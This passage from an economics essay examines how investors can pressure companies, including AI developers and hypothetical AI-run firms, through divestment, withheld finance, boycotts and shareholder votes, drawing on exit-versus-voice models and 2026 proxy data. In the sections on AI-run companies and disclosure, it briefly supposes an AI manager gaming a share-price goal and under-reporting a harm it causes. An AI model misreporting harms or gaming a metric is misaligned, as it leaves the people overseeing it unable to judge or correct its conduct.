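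Now suppose a fund owns 5% of the company and follows it closely. If the fund discovers the project, it will want to sell before the news comes out. Other investors will guess why, and the price will fall towards 90. That would cost the chief executive up to $1 million, twice what the project is worth to her. Because she expects this, she leaves the project alone, and the fund never has to sell.

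Alex Edmans (2009) applied a similar idea to long-term investment in *Blockholder Trading, Market Efficiency, and Managerial Myopia*. Managers may avoid research that lowers this year's profit because they fear investors will mistake the lower profit for failure. An informed large shareholder can tell whether the cause is research or failure, and will keep its shares if the research is good. This gives other investors some reason to be patient, and managers less reason to cut research.

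Real shareholders may be less willing to sell than these models assume. Most large ones are professional fund managers, who compete for other people's money. Dasgupta and Piacentino, in *The Wall Street Walk when Blockholders Compete for Flows*, show that this competition makes the threat to sell less credible, since a manager who sells is admitting to a bad choice. The threat is more credible when managers have more of their own money in the fund. Index funds can't threaten to sell because they hold whatever is in the index. But Cvijanovic, Dasgupta and Zachariadis argue in *The Wall Street Stampede* that funds whose investors can withdraw at short notice tend to sell after an informed shareholder does, which makes the price fall further and strengthens the threat.

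The argument so far concerns conduct that lowers the company's value. Suppose the chief executive launches a harmful product that raises it from 100 to 110. A fund that discovers this early and cares only about money will buy shares. A fund that sells for moral reasons gives other investors no reason to think the company is worth less, and once they know its motive, they can treat the sale as a chance to buy cheaply. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022), which compares selling with voting, likewise observes that Admati and Pfleiderer's result assumes selfish investors who want the manager to maximise value.

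The law can turn some harms that raise a company's value into harms that lower it. Suppose a harmful product adds 10 a share to profits but might lead to a court judgment that costs 30 a share. If the chance of losing in court is 20%, the expected cost is 6 and the product is still profitable. At 40%, the expected cost is 12, so the product lowers the company's value and an informed shareholder has a selfish reason to sell before the lawsuit. A threat to sell can then reinforce a liability law, but it can't replace one.

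This matters for AI developers because much of the harm people fear would fall on outsiders, and might be too large for any company to pay for. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most that amount, even if it causes $10 trillion in damage. Its shareholders will sell if they expect an accident that would bankrupt it, but they will value the risk at a tenth of what it costs everyone.

### Taking money out

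Some investors can withdraw their money from an organisation instead of selling their stake to someone else. The organisation then has less to spend, so the argument that exit disciplines it no longer depends on a share price.

When an investor redeems her shares in a mutual fund, the fund pays her in cash, selling some of its holdings if it doesn't have enough. Redemption disciplines the fund's managers because the fund shrinks, and so do their fees. It doesn't discipline the companies whose shares the fund sells, because other investors buy those shares and the companies lose no money.

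Selling shares can even reduce the pressure on companies. In 2018 the French bank Natixis lost more than $300 million on bets tied to the South Korean stock market and cut its holdings in American share funds by almost half. Some of the funds that shrank had often voted against managers on social questions. Saint-Jean found that companies in which those funds were important shareholders then had more scandals, provided that all their directors came up for election every year. An investor who leaves such a fund because of the companies it holds may therefore weaken one of those companies' few critics.

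Shareholders in an ordinary company usually have no right to take their money back, because lenders rely on it staying in the company and it is often tied up in assets, such as factories, that can't easily be divided. The main exception is the appraisal right. Under section 262 of the Delaware Code, shareholders who object to certain mergers can refuse the price on offer and require the company to pay them in cash what a court decides their shares were worth. If many object, a merger may become too expensive to complete. But the right covers only mergers and a few similar transactions, so shareholders couldn't use it to protest against a surveillance contract or the release of a dangerous model. Even in a merger, shareholders in a listed company generally don't have the right if they receive only listed shares in exchange.

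Some blockchain organisations go much further. Members of a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, pool digital currency and vote on how to spend it, and software carries out the result. MolochDAO, founded in 2019 to pay for work on the Ethereum blockchain, popularised a "rage quit" right. During a waiting period after a vote, members who didn't support the proposal can give up their shares and take their portion of the treasury. If members who own 30 of 100 shares rage-quit from a treasury of $1 million, they take $300,000 with them, which leaves too little for a plan to spend $800,000.

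Letting members leave with their share of the treasury protects a minority well, because the majority can't spend money that the minority has already taken out. It also attracts people who only want the money. In 2023 holders of more than half the tokens in Nouns DAO left with about $27 million. Many were traders who had bought tokens for less than their share of the treasury. Any organisation that offers this right will have the same problem if its shares trade below the value of its cash, however it behaves.

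An AI-run organisation could build such a right to withdraw money into the software that holds its funds, and its AI manager might then be unable to refuse a withdrawal. But little would be left to withdraw once the manager had spent the money on chips, buildings or a training run. The right therefore suits organisations that mostly hold cash better than large AI companies, which spend most of their cash as soon as they can.

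### Selling shares in an AI-run company

If an AI-run company funds its growth from profits, its cost of new capital matters little. If its founders hold a permanent majority of the votes, no one can take it over without their consent. And if its AI manager, like Luna at the shop in San Francisco, has no shares or salary, a lower share price can't reduce the manager's pay. When all three conditions hold, investors could sell for years without giving the manager a reason to do anything.

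The founders' own shares would still lose value, and they could rewrite the manager's instructions. So the threat of selling might influence the company through them, if they cared about the price and understood what the manager was doing. Like any other shareholder, they would gain financially from reform only if it cost less than the discount it removed.

They could also instruct the AI manager to maximise the share price. That would restore the link between price and decisions, and probably make it tighter than any human executive's pay package does. But a manager with that goal would look for the cheapest way to raise the price. It might improve the company's ratings, or find investors who don't object. If the company had plenty of cash, it could buy back the objectors' shares at 93.75, a good price for something that pays 100 on average. Selling would then at least take cash out of the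 company, but only because the manager chose to spend it that way.

Objectors who sell also give up their votes. Berk and van Binsbergen point out that people who sell because of a company's conduct usually care more about it than the people who buy from them. Losing those votes matters little if the founders always win. Otherwise, selling leaves the company with less critical owners, just as it can end up with less critical staff when employees leave for a rival with a better reputation.

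### Refusing to supply new money

When a company still needs outside money, however, investors who decline to buy newly issued shares withhold money from the company itself. The largest AI developers need a great deal of it. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sale in November 2026. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments falls due in the year from the end of September, out of roughly $900 billion over a longer period, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

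Even so, refusing to finance a company only works if nobody else provides the money. Suppose a company wants to raise $95 billion by issuing a billion shares at $95 each. If a fifth of investors refuse and the price is $93.75 instead, the company issues 1.3% more shares and still raises all the money. Berk and van Binsbergen think there are plenty of other investors for any profitable project, so refusing to finance one achieves little.

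That is probably right for an oil company that wants a few billion dollars. It is less certain for sums above $100 billion, which few groups of investors can replace quickly. Broccardo and colleagues cite a review of research which found that shunning listed shares has little or no lasting effect, but that shunning a company in other markets has more effect on its cost of capital. A lender who doesn't renew a loan, for example, gets its money back from the company, which has to find another lender by a fixed date.

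A few large companies supply much of Anthropic's money. Seven of them bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public one: Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC's investment arm. AMD's purchase counted towards an earlier promise to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic installed AMD's chips. Such a company could withhold more money than any university endowment could, and it knows more about Anthropic than most investors do. But five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, so refusing to invest would also hurt one of their own customers. Zinner notes that their contracts give them rights over when Anthropic can draw some of its financing, but found no sign that any of them had used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

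Investors' influence also depends on when the company needs money. Before the November sale, a widespread refusal to buy might have forced Anthropic to cut its plans. With $117 billion in hand, it could meet the next year's commitments even if every investor refused to give it more. But the $117 billion is only 13% of its total commitments, and the rest has to come from customers, lenders or new shareholders. If revenue grows fast enough to cover the rest, investors will already have had most of their influence. If it doesn't, Anthropic will need them again, and they can attach conditions to the money.

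## A formal comparison of selling, boycotting and voting

Shareholders can vote on what a company does, as well as sell their shares. In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo and colleagues use one mathematical model to compare voting, selling shares and boycotting products. The model covers polluting companies run by people and does not include AI.

Each company causes harm *h* to the world. It can avoid the harm by paying a fixed cost *d* out of its profits, so reform is worthwhile for society if *h* is greater than *d*. The harm is spread across so many people that no investor or customer would notice her own part of it, so purely selfish people would do nothing.

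Broccardo and colleagues assume that some people also care about others. Such a person counts each unit of gain or loss to anyone else as *λ* (lambda) units of her own. If *λ* is 0, she is purely selfish, and if it is 1, she cares about strangers as much as herself. Suppose a doctor gains 20 from a vaccine that costs her 30, and her vaccination spares other people harm worth 100. She will get vaccinated if 20 + 100*λ* is more than 30, that is, if her *λ* is above 0.1.

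### How a shareholder would vote

Suppose *h* is 100, *d* is 60, and 1,000 people with equal shares in the company hold a binding vote on reform. A shareholder whose *λ* is 0.01 reasons as if her vote will decide the outcome, since it makes no difference otherwise.

1. Reform would cost her 60 / 1,000 = 0.06.
2. It would spare the world 100 and cost the other shareholders 59.94, so everyone else would gain about 40.
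3. She counts a hundredth of that gain, or 0.4.
4. Because 0.4 is more than 0.06, she votes for reform.

She would vote the same way with any *λ* above 0.0015. The threshold falls as the number of shareholders grows, so in a very large company anyone who cares about others at all votes for reform when *h* is greater than *d* and against it otherwise. A majority who care only slightly is therefore enough to produce the best outcome for society. The vote works like a tax, because even shareholders who opposed reform pay their share of the cost.

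Large shareholders have more to lose. Someone who owns a fraction *s* of the company votes for reform only if her *λ* is above *sd* / (*h* − (1 − *s*)*d*).

| Stake in the company | Her loss from reform | *λ* she needs to vote for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.0015 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.015 |
| 20% | 12 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 30 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 60 | 0.60 |

Economists usually think large shareholders are good for a company because they have a reason to watch its managers. But when the company harms outsiders, their large stake makes them reluctant to fix the problem.

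Broccardo and colleagues apply this to DuPont, an American chemical company. In 1984 DuPont could have paid about $19 million to burn a toxic substance called PFOA, but it dumped the PFOA into the Ohio River instead, which did about $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of the company and would have borne $3.8 million of the cost of burning it. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market would have borne about 19 cents. Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family took part in the decision, so the case illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't explain why DuPont polluted.

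### Why selling and boycotting do worse

The managers in the model want the highest share price, and people who object to the harm buy shares only in reformed companies. Their buying raises the share price of reformed companies until it matches that of unreformed ones, even though a reformed company earns 60 less. Selfish investors then prefer unreformed companies, which earn more and cost the same. This demand supports the share price of unreformed companies, so fewer managers have a reason to reform.

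If a fraction *m* of investors divest, the fraction of companies that reform is *m* − *km*(1 − *m*), where *k* is the cost of reform divided by the discount that investors normally require for holding a risky share. When *k* is 0.5, 5.5% of companies reform if 10% of investors divest, and 37.5% reform if half of investors divest. When *k* is above 1, a small campaign has no effect.

Few people would divest, because they would pay most of the cost of reform themselves. They would accept lower earnings on every share they hold, while selfish investors collected higher ones. In a vote, all the shareholders split the cost. Broccardo and colleagues show that a person divests only if her *λ* times *h* is at least three-quarters of *d*. With a harm of 100 and a cost of 60, she needs a *λ* of at least 0.45, about 300 times what she needed to vote for reform.

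The figure of 0.45 is for the most favourable case. When *k* is 0.5, the first person to sell needs a *λ* of 0.9, and someone who expects everyone else to sell still needs 0.5. Each sale makes the next one more worthwhile, so a well-known investor such as Norway's sovereign wealth fund could lead others to sell, but only if enough other people care a great deal. Broccardo and colleagues take laboratory experiments to be consistent with some people having a *λ* slightly above 0.25. At 0.25, nobody would divest unless the harm was at least three times the cost of avoiding it.

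The same mathematics applies to boycotts. Boycotters pay extra for goods from reformed companies, while selfish customers buy the cheaper goods from the rest. Other people are less likely to offset a boycott than a sale of shares, because investors will readily swap one share for a similar one, but few customers want much more of a product just because it is slightly cheaper. If shares are very easy to replace, a campaigner will therefore do better by persuading customers than investors.

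Employees may be even harder to replace. Broccardo and colleagues expect a boycott by highly qualified workers to be more effective than one by customers, which fits the success of OpenAI's staff in 2023. They also find that if one employer dominates a labour market, a large enough group of workers can make it reform without losing anything themselves.

Exit also works only if managers believe that people will stay away. Once companies have reformed, the people who divested could make more money by buying shares in unreformed ones at the same price, and managers who expect this will ignore the campaign. Large organisations can make more credible promises than individuals. In June 2020 the consumer goods company Unilever announced that it would stop advertising on Facebook and Twitter in the United States for the rest of the year. The public could check whether Unilever kept this promise,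 which it can't do for an individual's pledge to QuitGPT.

### When leaving does better

The comparison changes if most people are purely selfish, or if reform costs more than the harm it prevents.

| Situation | Binding vote | Selling or boycotting |
|---|---|---|
| Reform is worthwhile and most people care at least slightly | All companies reform | Some or none reform, unless everyone cares a great deal |
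| Reform is worthwhile but most people are purely selfish | None reform | Some may reform, but never all |
| Reform costs more than the harm | None reform | None reform, or some do so wastefully |

Leaving can work without a majority. Suppose 40% of investors have a *λ* of 1, the other 60% are purely selfish, and *k* is again 0.5. A vote would fail at every company, but the 40% would divest and 28% of companies would reform. But this depends on how strongly the minority cares. If the 40% had a *λ* of only 0.1, none of them would divest and no companies would reform.

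Exit can also make society worse off. Suppose the harm is only 55, so spending 60 to avoid it wastes 5. Shareholders who weigh both the harm and the cost would vote against reform. But if everyone has a *λ* of 1 and expects everyone else to divest, each person gives up only about 50 for every further company that her divesting causes to reform. She values the avoided harm at 55, so she divests too, and every company wastes 5. Voters can make a similar mistake if they count the harm but ignore the cost to other shareholders. A voter with a *λ* of 0.01 would then weigh 0.55 against her own loss of 0.06 and vote for the wasteful reform.

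The model treats people's concern for others as fixed, so it leaves out one of the main purposes of a boycott: to change minds. Broccardo and colleagues accept that exit does this better than voice, because the news media can report on a campaign every time someone famous joins it but have little reason to cover a shareholder vote more than twice. They also cite a study of 90 American boycotts, of which 24 at least partly succeeded, and research suggesting that boycotts work mostly by damaging a company's reputation. This advantage doesn't make exit more likely to serve a good cause, since a determined minority can also win publicity for a bad one.

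### Whether the assumptions hold for an AI-run company

The case for voting assumes that the vote is binding, everyone knows about the harm, shareholders are diversified, most of them care slightly about the harm, and every share carries an equal vote. Nobody has tested the model on an AI-run company, but we can work out what would happen if each assumption failed.

American shareholders generally have no binding vote on business decisions. They do elect directors, but Fox and Patel (2026), in *Socially-Minded Investors and Corporate Behavior*, found no case in which a promise of reform had decided such an election. Shareholders mostly choose directors for their ability to run the business, so a single harm carries little weight among their other considerations. Without a binding vote, a company might not reform even if nearly all its shareholders want it to.

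Winning a vote wouldn't guarantee reform either. Most resolutions have to leave managers some discretion, and Fox and Patel expect managers to use it to favour profit. An AI-run company might have an advantage, because its directors could write the resolution into the AI manager's instructions. Shareholders would still need a way to check that the manager had followed them.

A takeover could also undo the reform. Suppose a company is worth 500 before reform and 440 after it. A bidder offers shareholders 450 and announces that, once it has a majority, it will force the remaining shareholders to sell at 445. Each small shareholder knows that her choice is unlikely to decide the outcome, so she accepts 450, even if she would have voted against the bid. The bidder then reverses the reform and gains 50. Broccardo and colleagues note that court rulings and takeover defences have made it hard to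 buy an American company that most of its shareholders don't want to sell.

The comparison treats the harm as known, but the harm from an AI system may be much harder to estimate than the harm from a chemical. An expected harm of 100 could mean a 1% chance of a disaster that costs 10,000. A shareholder who accepts that estimate votes for reform. One who puts the chance at 0.5% expects a harm of 50, less than the 60 that reform costs, and votes against it however much she cares about others. The result then depends on what most shareholders believe about the risk, whether or not they are right.

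In an earlier version of the article, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2021) suggested treating such disagreements as differences in *λ*, because someone who thinks the harm is half as large behaves like someone who cares half as much. That works for selling, where the model always multiplies *h* by *λ*, but not for voting, where people also compare the harm with the cost to other shareholders. The published article omits the suggestion.

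Shareholders' and customers' concern for others doesn't help if the company hides the harm it does. An AI manager that reported a harm of 40 instead of 100 would lead even the most altruistic shareholders to vote against reform. People who might have sold their shares or boycotted the company wouldn't know they had a reason to. Broccardo and colleagues concede that hidden information weakens both exit and voice, and that it isn't obvious which is weakened more. In DuPont's case, Fox and Patel doubt that outsiders knew enough in advance to propose a vote on burning the waste.

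Broccardo and colleagues hope that funds will investigate companies on their investors' behalf. If it had cost a fund $1 million to put the question to DuPont's shareholders, anyone with a *λ* above about 0.003 would have been willing to pay their part of the cost. Fox and Patel are more doubtful, because a typical investor owns shares in hundreds or thousands of companies, and somebody would have to estimate the harms and costs at each one. AI could make that research much cheaper, but it would still depend on what companies disclose.

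Hart and Zingales have since proposed, with Hélène Landemore, that a random sample of a fund's investors meet to set guidelines for its votes. Fox and Patel think this may be worth trying, but they expect that the people who agree to serve will care more than average about social questions. They also estimate that broad index funds hold at most a quarter of American shares.

Founders, early investors and suppliers may own large stakes in an AI-run company, as they do in AI developers. An owner with a 20% stake needs a *λ* of at least 0.23 to support reform, so caring slightly is no longer enough.

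Employees can be reluctant for a different reason. An engineer with $5 million in shares owns a tiny fraction of a company worth $1 trillion, but those shares may be most of her wealth. The model assumes that losing a dollar matters equally to her whether she is rich or poor. If each lost dollar matters more to her as she gets poorer, she may vote against a reform that would halve the share price, even though she would support one that lowered it less.

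**A majority who care slightly.** Broccardo and colleagues cite experiments in which investors chose socially responsible investments despite expecting lower returns. But these investors may not have had the motive that the model assumes. *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (Oehmke and Opp, 2024) cites research suggesting that many people want the "warm glow" of having done their part. Someone who gets that glow from buying a fund with a green label may not check whether the purchase prevented any harm.

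People may also care mainly about those close to them. If only 40 of the 100 units of harm fall in a shareholder's own country, and most of the other shareholders live there too, she weighs 40 units of harm against a cost of 60 and votes against reform. Some shareholders are companies, and a chip company that owns shares in its customer will probably vote for whatever sells more chips. If selfish shareholders hold most of the votes, voting achieves nothing, and leaving is more effective if a minority cares strongly enough.

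**Equal votes for every share.** Suppose founders own 20% of the shares but have 71% of the votes, as in the earlier example, and act together. Reform passes only if their *λ* is above 0.23. This threshold is lower than the 0.43 that would apply if they owned half the company, because outside investors bear more of the cost, but it is still about 150 times a small shareholder's.

Broccardo and colleagues give Facebook, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, as an example of a company that shareholders can't steer by voting. Anthropic's founders also have a narrow majority of its general shareholder vote. Shareholders can still sell, but this works only if the founders mind a lower share price. Founders who expect shareholders to vote for expensive reforms also have a reason to give themselves extra votes before they sell any shares. Shareholders may therefore lack equal votes at the companies where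 a vote would matter most.

### When rivals take over the harmful business

The model also assumes that a company produces as much after reform as before, so no rival takes its place. Fox and Patel doubt this. Suppose an AI developer withdraws a dangerous product and a competitor's version then causes 70 of the original 100 units of harm. Withdrawing the product prevents only 30 units, at a cost of 60, so even altruistic shareholders would vote to keep selling it. If they could vote on all the competitors at once, reform would prevent the full 100 units at each company, and they would vote for it. But companies with controlling founders or private owners might not take part.

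This objection seems stronger for AI than for DuPont. Burning DuPont's waste would have protected the Ohio River from that waste regardless of what other chemical companies did. But a customer who can't buy a surveillance tool from one developer may buy it from another.

Fox and Patel conclude that reformers should put their effort into government, whose rules can bind a whole industry. A single contest over directors at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble cost the two sides about $60 million, and campaigns at hundreds of companies would use up money and energy that could go into politics. Broccardo and colleagues reply that shareholders can adapt a reform to each company and that their influence extends across national borders. That reach could be important for AI developers, which sell worldwide, but only where shareholders have a real say in the company.

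### Investing only in companies that reform

Besides voting or shunning a whole industry, investors can reward reform. Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier (2024), in *Socially Responsible Divestment*, study a large investor who buys shares in a harmful company only if it has reformed. This gives managers a reason to act, but buying the shares also helps the company expand.

Suppose a company would cause 95 units of harm if an investor refused ever to buy its shares. If she instead buys them after a reform that cuts the harm from each product from one unit to half a unit, and her investment lets the company grow from 100 products to 110, the total harm is 55 units. If the reform cuts the harm from each product by only a tenth, the total is 99 units, and refusing to buy would have been better. Edmans and colleagues suggest excluding industries such as controversial weapons, where companies can do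 little to reduce the harm, and rewarding reform in industries such as fossil fuels, where they can do more.

Managers may not believe an investor who promises to buy shares if the company reforms. If she cares only about harm, she has no reason to buy after the reform, since her money would only help the company grow. Managers who foresee this won't reform. An investor who also wants a profit will keep her promise, so caring more about harm can lead to more harm. In a revised version of the paper, Edmans and colleagues find that companies reform only when the investor's concern about harm is neither very weak nor very strong.

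The two versions differ on whether companies should disclose more. In the 2024 version, disclosure helps because it lets the investor see which companies have reformed. In the revised version, it can also do harm, because the share price then reflects more of the cost of reform, which discourages managers from reforming.

Rink, Dumrose and Matheis (2025) found that socially responsible investors put less money into companies with high carbon emissions and more into companies that were already green, which reduces the investors' influence where it could do the most good. Companies in which these investors held larger stakes were more likely to promise to cut emissions, but did not cut them more than other companies did.

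Oehmke and Opp consider investors who provide new money instead of buying existing shares. In their model, a fund offers a company cheap finance on condition that it uses a clean technology, and ordinary investors supply the rest at market rates. The fund could write the condition into a bond or buy special shares that control the choice of technology.

This makes a difference only if the fund counts the harm a company would do without its money, and accepts a lower return to prevent it. A fund that counts only the harm done by companies it owns will buy companies that would have been clean anyway. In the simplest case, with a harm of 100 and a cost of 60, the fund needs a *λ* above 0.6, the same threshold as for someone who owns the whole company. Such a fund may struggle to attract savers, because everyone benefits from the cleaner company whether or not they contributed. Oehmke and Opp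 suggest that the state could invest on its citizens' behalf, or that savers who get a warm glow from contributing could pay.

Conditional finance might suit AI developers, which need a great deal of outside money. For example, a lender could require a developer to pay for independent safety tests, as long as it could verify that they took place. This could work even if the founders held most of the votes, provided they wanted the money enough to agree. But in Oehmke and Opp's model, ordinary investors have plenty of money and set no conditions, so the company accepts the fund's terms only if they leave it no worse off than polluting would. An AI developer popular with investors could likewise expect its lender to cover the full cost of the reform.

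## Shareholder votes and stewardship codes

In Broccardo and colleagues' model, voting works well because each small shareholder bears so little of the cost of reform. But a small shareholder also has little reason to find out what she is voting on. Suppose someone who owns 0.01% of a company spends $10,000 investigating it and pressing for changes, and this raises the company's value by $10 million. Her share of the gain is $1,000, so she loses $9,000, while the other shareholders gain $9,999,000 without spending anything.

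A shareholder with a fraction *s* of a company gains from spending *c* to raise its value by *G* only if *sG* is greater than *c*. If a reform costs $10,000 to bring about and raises the company's value by $10 million, a shareholder with 0.01% gets only $1,000 of the gain. She would need more than 0.1% to profit. Twenty holders of 0.01% could split the cost and make $500 each, but each would do better by letting the other nineteen pay. This is the problem of dispersed ownership, in which shares belong to so many people that none gains much by monitoring the company. If the reform is meant to stop a harm to outsiders, it may lower the company's value, and then she doesn't even get the $1,000.

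### Index funds

Many people now own shares through index funds, which buy every company in a market index. The three largest managers of these funds, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, are together the largest shareholder in almost all of the large American companies in the S&P 500, according to *The Shareholder Democracy Lie* (Gramitto Ricci, Greenwood and Sautter, 2025). Voting power over these companies is therefore much more concentrated than the savings invested in them.

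That makes it possible for a tiny shareholder to win. In 2021 a little-known hedge fund called Engine No. 1 owned 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil. It did the investigating behind its campaign and won three seats on the board because BlackRock and other big institutions backed it with their votes. Matera's *AI, Identity-Driven Shareholder Activism, and the Future of Corporate Governance* treats this as a model for future campaigns.

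Index fund managers have little reason to do the investigating themselves. Suppose a manager's funds own 8% of a company and charge investors 0.04% a year. If the manager's efforts raise the company's value by $10 million, the funds' investors gain $800,000, but the manager's fees rise by only $320 a year. Rival funds that track the same index gain just as much without spending anything. An index fund also can't easily sell the shares, so it can influence the company only by talking to it and voting.

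Index funds might be unusually good owners in one respect, because they also own shares in other companies that an AI company could harm. Suppose an AI company could spend $60 million to prevent $80 million of damage to other listed companies. An investor who held only the AI company would vote against this. A fund that owned 8% of all these companies would pay $4.8 million of the cost and avoid $6.4 million of the damage, so it should vote in favour. But the argument covers only harm to other companies in the index. It also assumes that the fund has estimated the damage, which again raises the problem of who pays for the research.

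### When founders hold the votes

Dual-class shares carry unequal votes, like the founders' shares in the earlier example. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who tracks American share listings, found in *Initial Public Offerings* (2026) that 37 of the 90 operating companies that listed in 2025 (41%) had dual-class shares. Among technology companies, it was 15 of 31 (48%). Over the whole period since 1980, the figure was about 10%.

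Investors haven't obviously suffered from buying these shares. In their first three years on the market, dual-class technology companies beat similar listed companies by 18.6 percentage points, while single-class technology companies trailed by 2.4. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (2026), a survey of the research, suggests that protecting a founder's vision may have value. Another possible explanation is that founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can insist on extra votes. These figures cover only returns to shareholders and don't measure how the companies treat anyone else.

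Alphabet and Meta are large AI developers run by people and controlled by their founders. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten and belong almost entirely to insiders, and its Class C shares carry none. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial data company, Class B makes up 6.9% of the shares and 58.9% of the votes. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, which it can issue in any number without weakening the founders' control. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes. Outside shareholders can't outvote the founders at either company, nor on most matters at Anthropic.

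In 2026 shareholders of Alphabet and Meta voted on whether to give every share one vote. The proposal failed, with 31.1% support at Alphabet and 26.5% at Meta. Neither company publishes results by class of share, but we can estimate how outsiders voted by subtracting insiders' votes from the votes against. This gives 95.9% support at Alphabet and 85.2% at Meta, where *Meta AGM Results* subtracts only Zuckerberg's votes.

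These estimates are upper limits because they assume that the holders of the subtracted shares all voted no. If some didn't vote, or voted yes, outsiders' support was lower, but a great many would have had to do so to turn 95.9% into a minority. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) also concludes that most independent shareholders at both companies wanted equal votes.

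### What shareholders have asked AI companies to do

Shareholders who file proposals about AI mostly ask for a report. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Mishra, 2025) presents research by ISS STOXX, whose group advises investors on voting. The subjects included privacy, child safety, misinformation, bias and monitoring at work, lost jobs, surveillance, weapons, and the energy and water that data centres use. Some shareholders asked who on the board was responsible for AI. The list is broad because it covers proposals at companies where AI is central to the business, even if the proposal didn't mention AI, but it doesn't include slowing the development of more capable models.

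Shareholder proposals on AI won their highest votes in 2024. A union-linked fund's request that Netflix report on its use of AI won 43.3% of the vote, and a similar request at Apple won 37.5%, according to Governance Intelligence's *AI ethics proposal attracts support among Netflix shareholders* (2024). The same request won 24% at Warner Bros. Discovery but only 2% at Paramount. The Conference Board's *Proxy Voting Weekly Digest* (2024) attributes part of the difference to Paramount's dual-class shares.

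Support has since dropped. Shareholders filed 18 AI proposals in the first half of 2026, and the 13 that reached a vote averaged 7.8% support, down from 10.4% a year earlier (Mishra, *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, 2026). Glass Lewis found that average support at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. At IBM, which has no controlling founder, an AI proposal got 2.4% (Boardroom Alpha, *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard*, 2026).

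The 2026 results below come from Glass Lewis, the analysis of Alphabet's meeting, and Meta's official count in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The last column subtracts insiders' votes as described above.

| Request | Company | Support | Outsiders' support, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on AI, data centres and climate targets | Amazon | 18.4% | No controlling founder |
| Report on oversight of the data used for AI | Alphabet | 12.2% | 37.6% |
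| The same | Meta | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Assessment of data protection in AI chatbots | Meta | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI | Alphabet | 1.5% | 4.6% |

Founder control makes support for the AI proposals in the table look much weaker than it was, but all of them would still have lost if every share had carried an equal vote. The proposal for equal votes would have passed easily under that rule. Outside shareholders have so far cared more about their own rights than about what the companies do with AI.

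Shareholders also seem to prefer requesting reports to telling boards what to do. A modest proposal to make the audit committee responsible for AI got less than a third as much support as one requesting a report on data. Glass Lewis interprets this as reluctance to overrule a board unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Concern about AI is not confined to one political camp. The data proposal came from a conservative campaign group, the National Legal and Policy Center, while faith-based and labour-linked funds sponsored many of the other proposals at Alphabet.

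Most American shareholder proposals are only requests, so a company can ignore one that passes, though even one that fails may have an effect. The analysis of Alphabet's meeting credits the audit committee proposal with influencing the company before the vote, because Alphabet had set up a risk and compliance committee in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the proposal. The proposal may have prompted the committee, but a company of Alphabet's size had plenty of other reasons to want one.

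### The rules on proposals and proxy advice

Shareholders can put these questions to a vote because of Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The rule requires a listed company to include qualifying proposals in the voting papers it sends to every shareholder. Someone who has held $2,000 of shares for three years can file one. Without the rule, she would have to reach the other shareholders at her own expense, leaving her in the same position as the investor who spends $10,000 to get $1,000.

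Companies can exclude shareholder proposals on certain grounds. Until recently, they normally first asked the SEC's staff, which sent a "no-action letter" if it agreed. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these letters were not binding but in practice settled which proposals went to a vote. The staff stopped answering most such requests in November 2025 and all of them in August 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026).

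In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed that it could exclude five, the sponsors withdrew three, and shareholders voted on the other four. In 2026, with its new freedom to exclude proposals, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. Alphabet and Meta hardly used this freedom, perhaps because their founders' votes already protected them. Across the market, Morningstar found that the number of resolutions put to a vote had roughly halved in two years, while support for those voted on had changed little.

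In September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed abolishing the rule. Under the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), state law and each company's own documents would decide whether shareholders could make proposals. If a proposal was left out of the official papers, companies would also get more discretion to vote on it for shareholders who had authorised them to vote, though shareholders could opt out. *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* (2026) points out that state law leaves many of the resulting questions open. Public comments closed on 20 November, and in early December opponents were asking Congress to resist, including McRitchie in *Lobby Day* (2026).

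*SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins complained of a "tyranny of the minority" because one person was behind about 41% of the proposals that went to a vote in the latest season, and only 8% of that person's proposals won a majority. He has a point, since companies must deal with proposals that nearly everyone rejects. But "tyranny" overstates the power of someone whose proposals fail 92% of the time. Even that record is better than that of environmental and social proposals in the first half of 2026, none of which won a majority.

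A 2025 Texas law lets certain companies set a higher threshold, accepting proposals only from shareholders who own at least $1 million of shares or 3% of the company, whichever is less, and who also solicit the holders of 67% of the votes. *Corporate Disenfranchisement* (Gramitto Ricci and Sautter, 2026) compares this ownership requirement with the holdings of the typical American family that owns shares directly, which are about $15,000.

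Proxy advisers, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis, study thousands of company ballots and recommend how to vote. When ownership is dispersed, they let many investors share the cost of one analyst. Executive pay packages that ISS opposed in 2026 got 28 percentage points less support than those it backed, according to *Staying Alive*. Some of that gap would exist without ISS, because investors and advisers dislike the same packages. ISS supported only 13% of social proposals that year, so sponsors of AI proposals usually lack its support.

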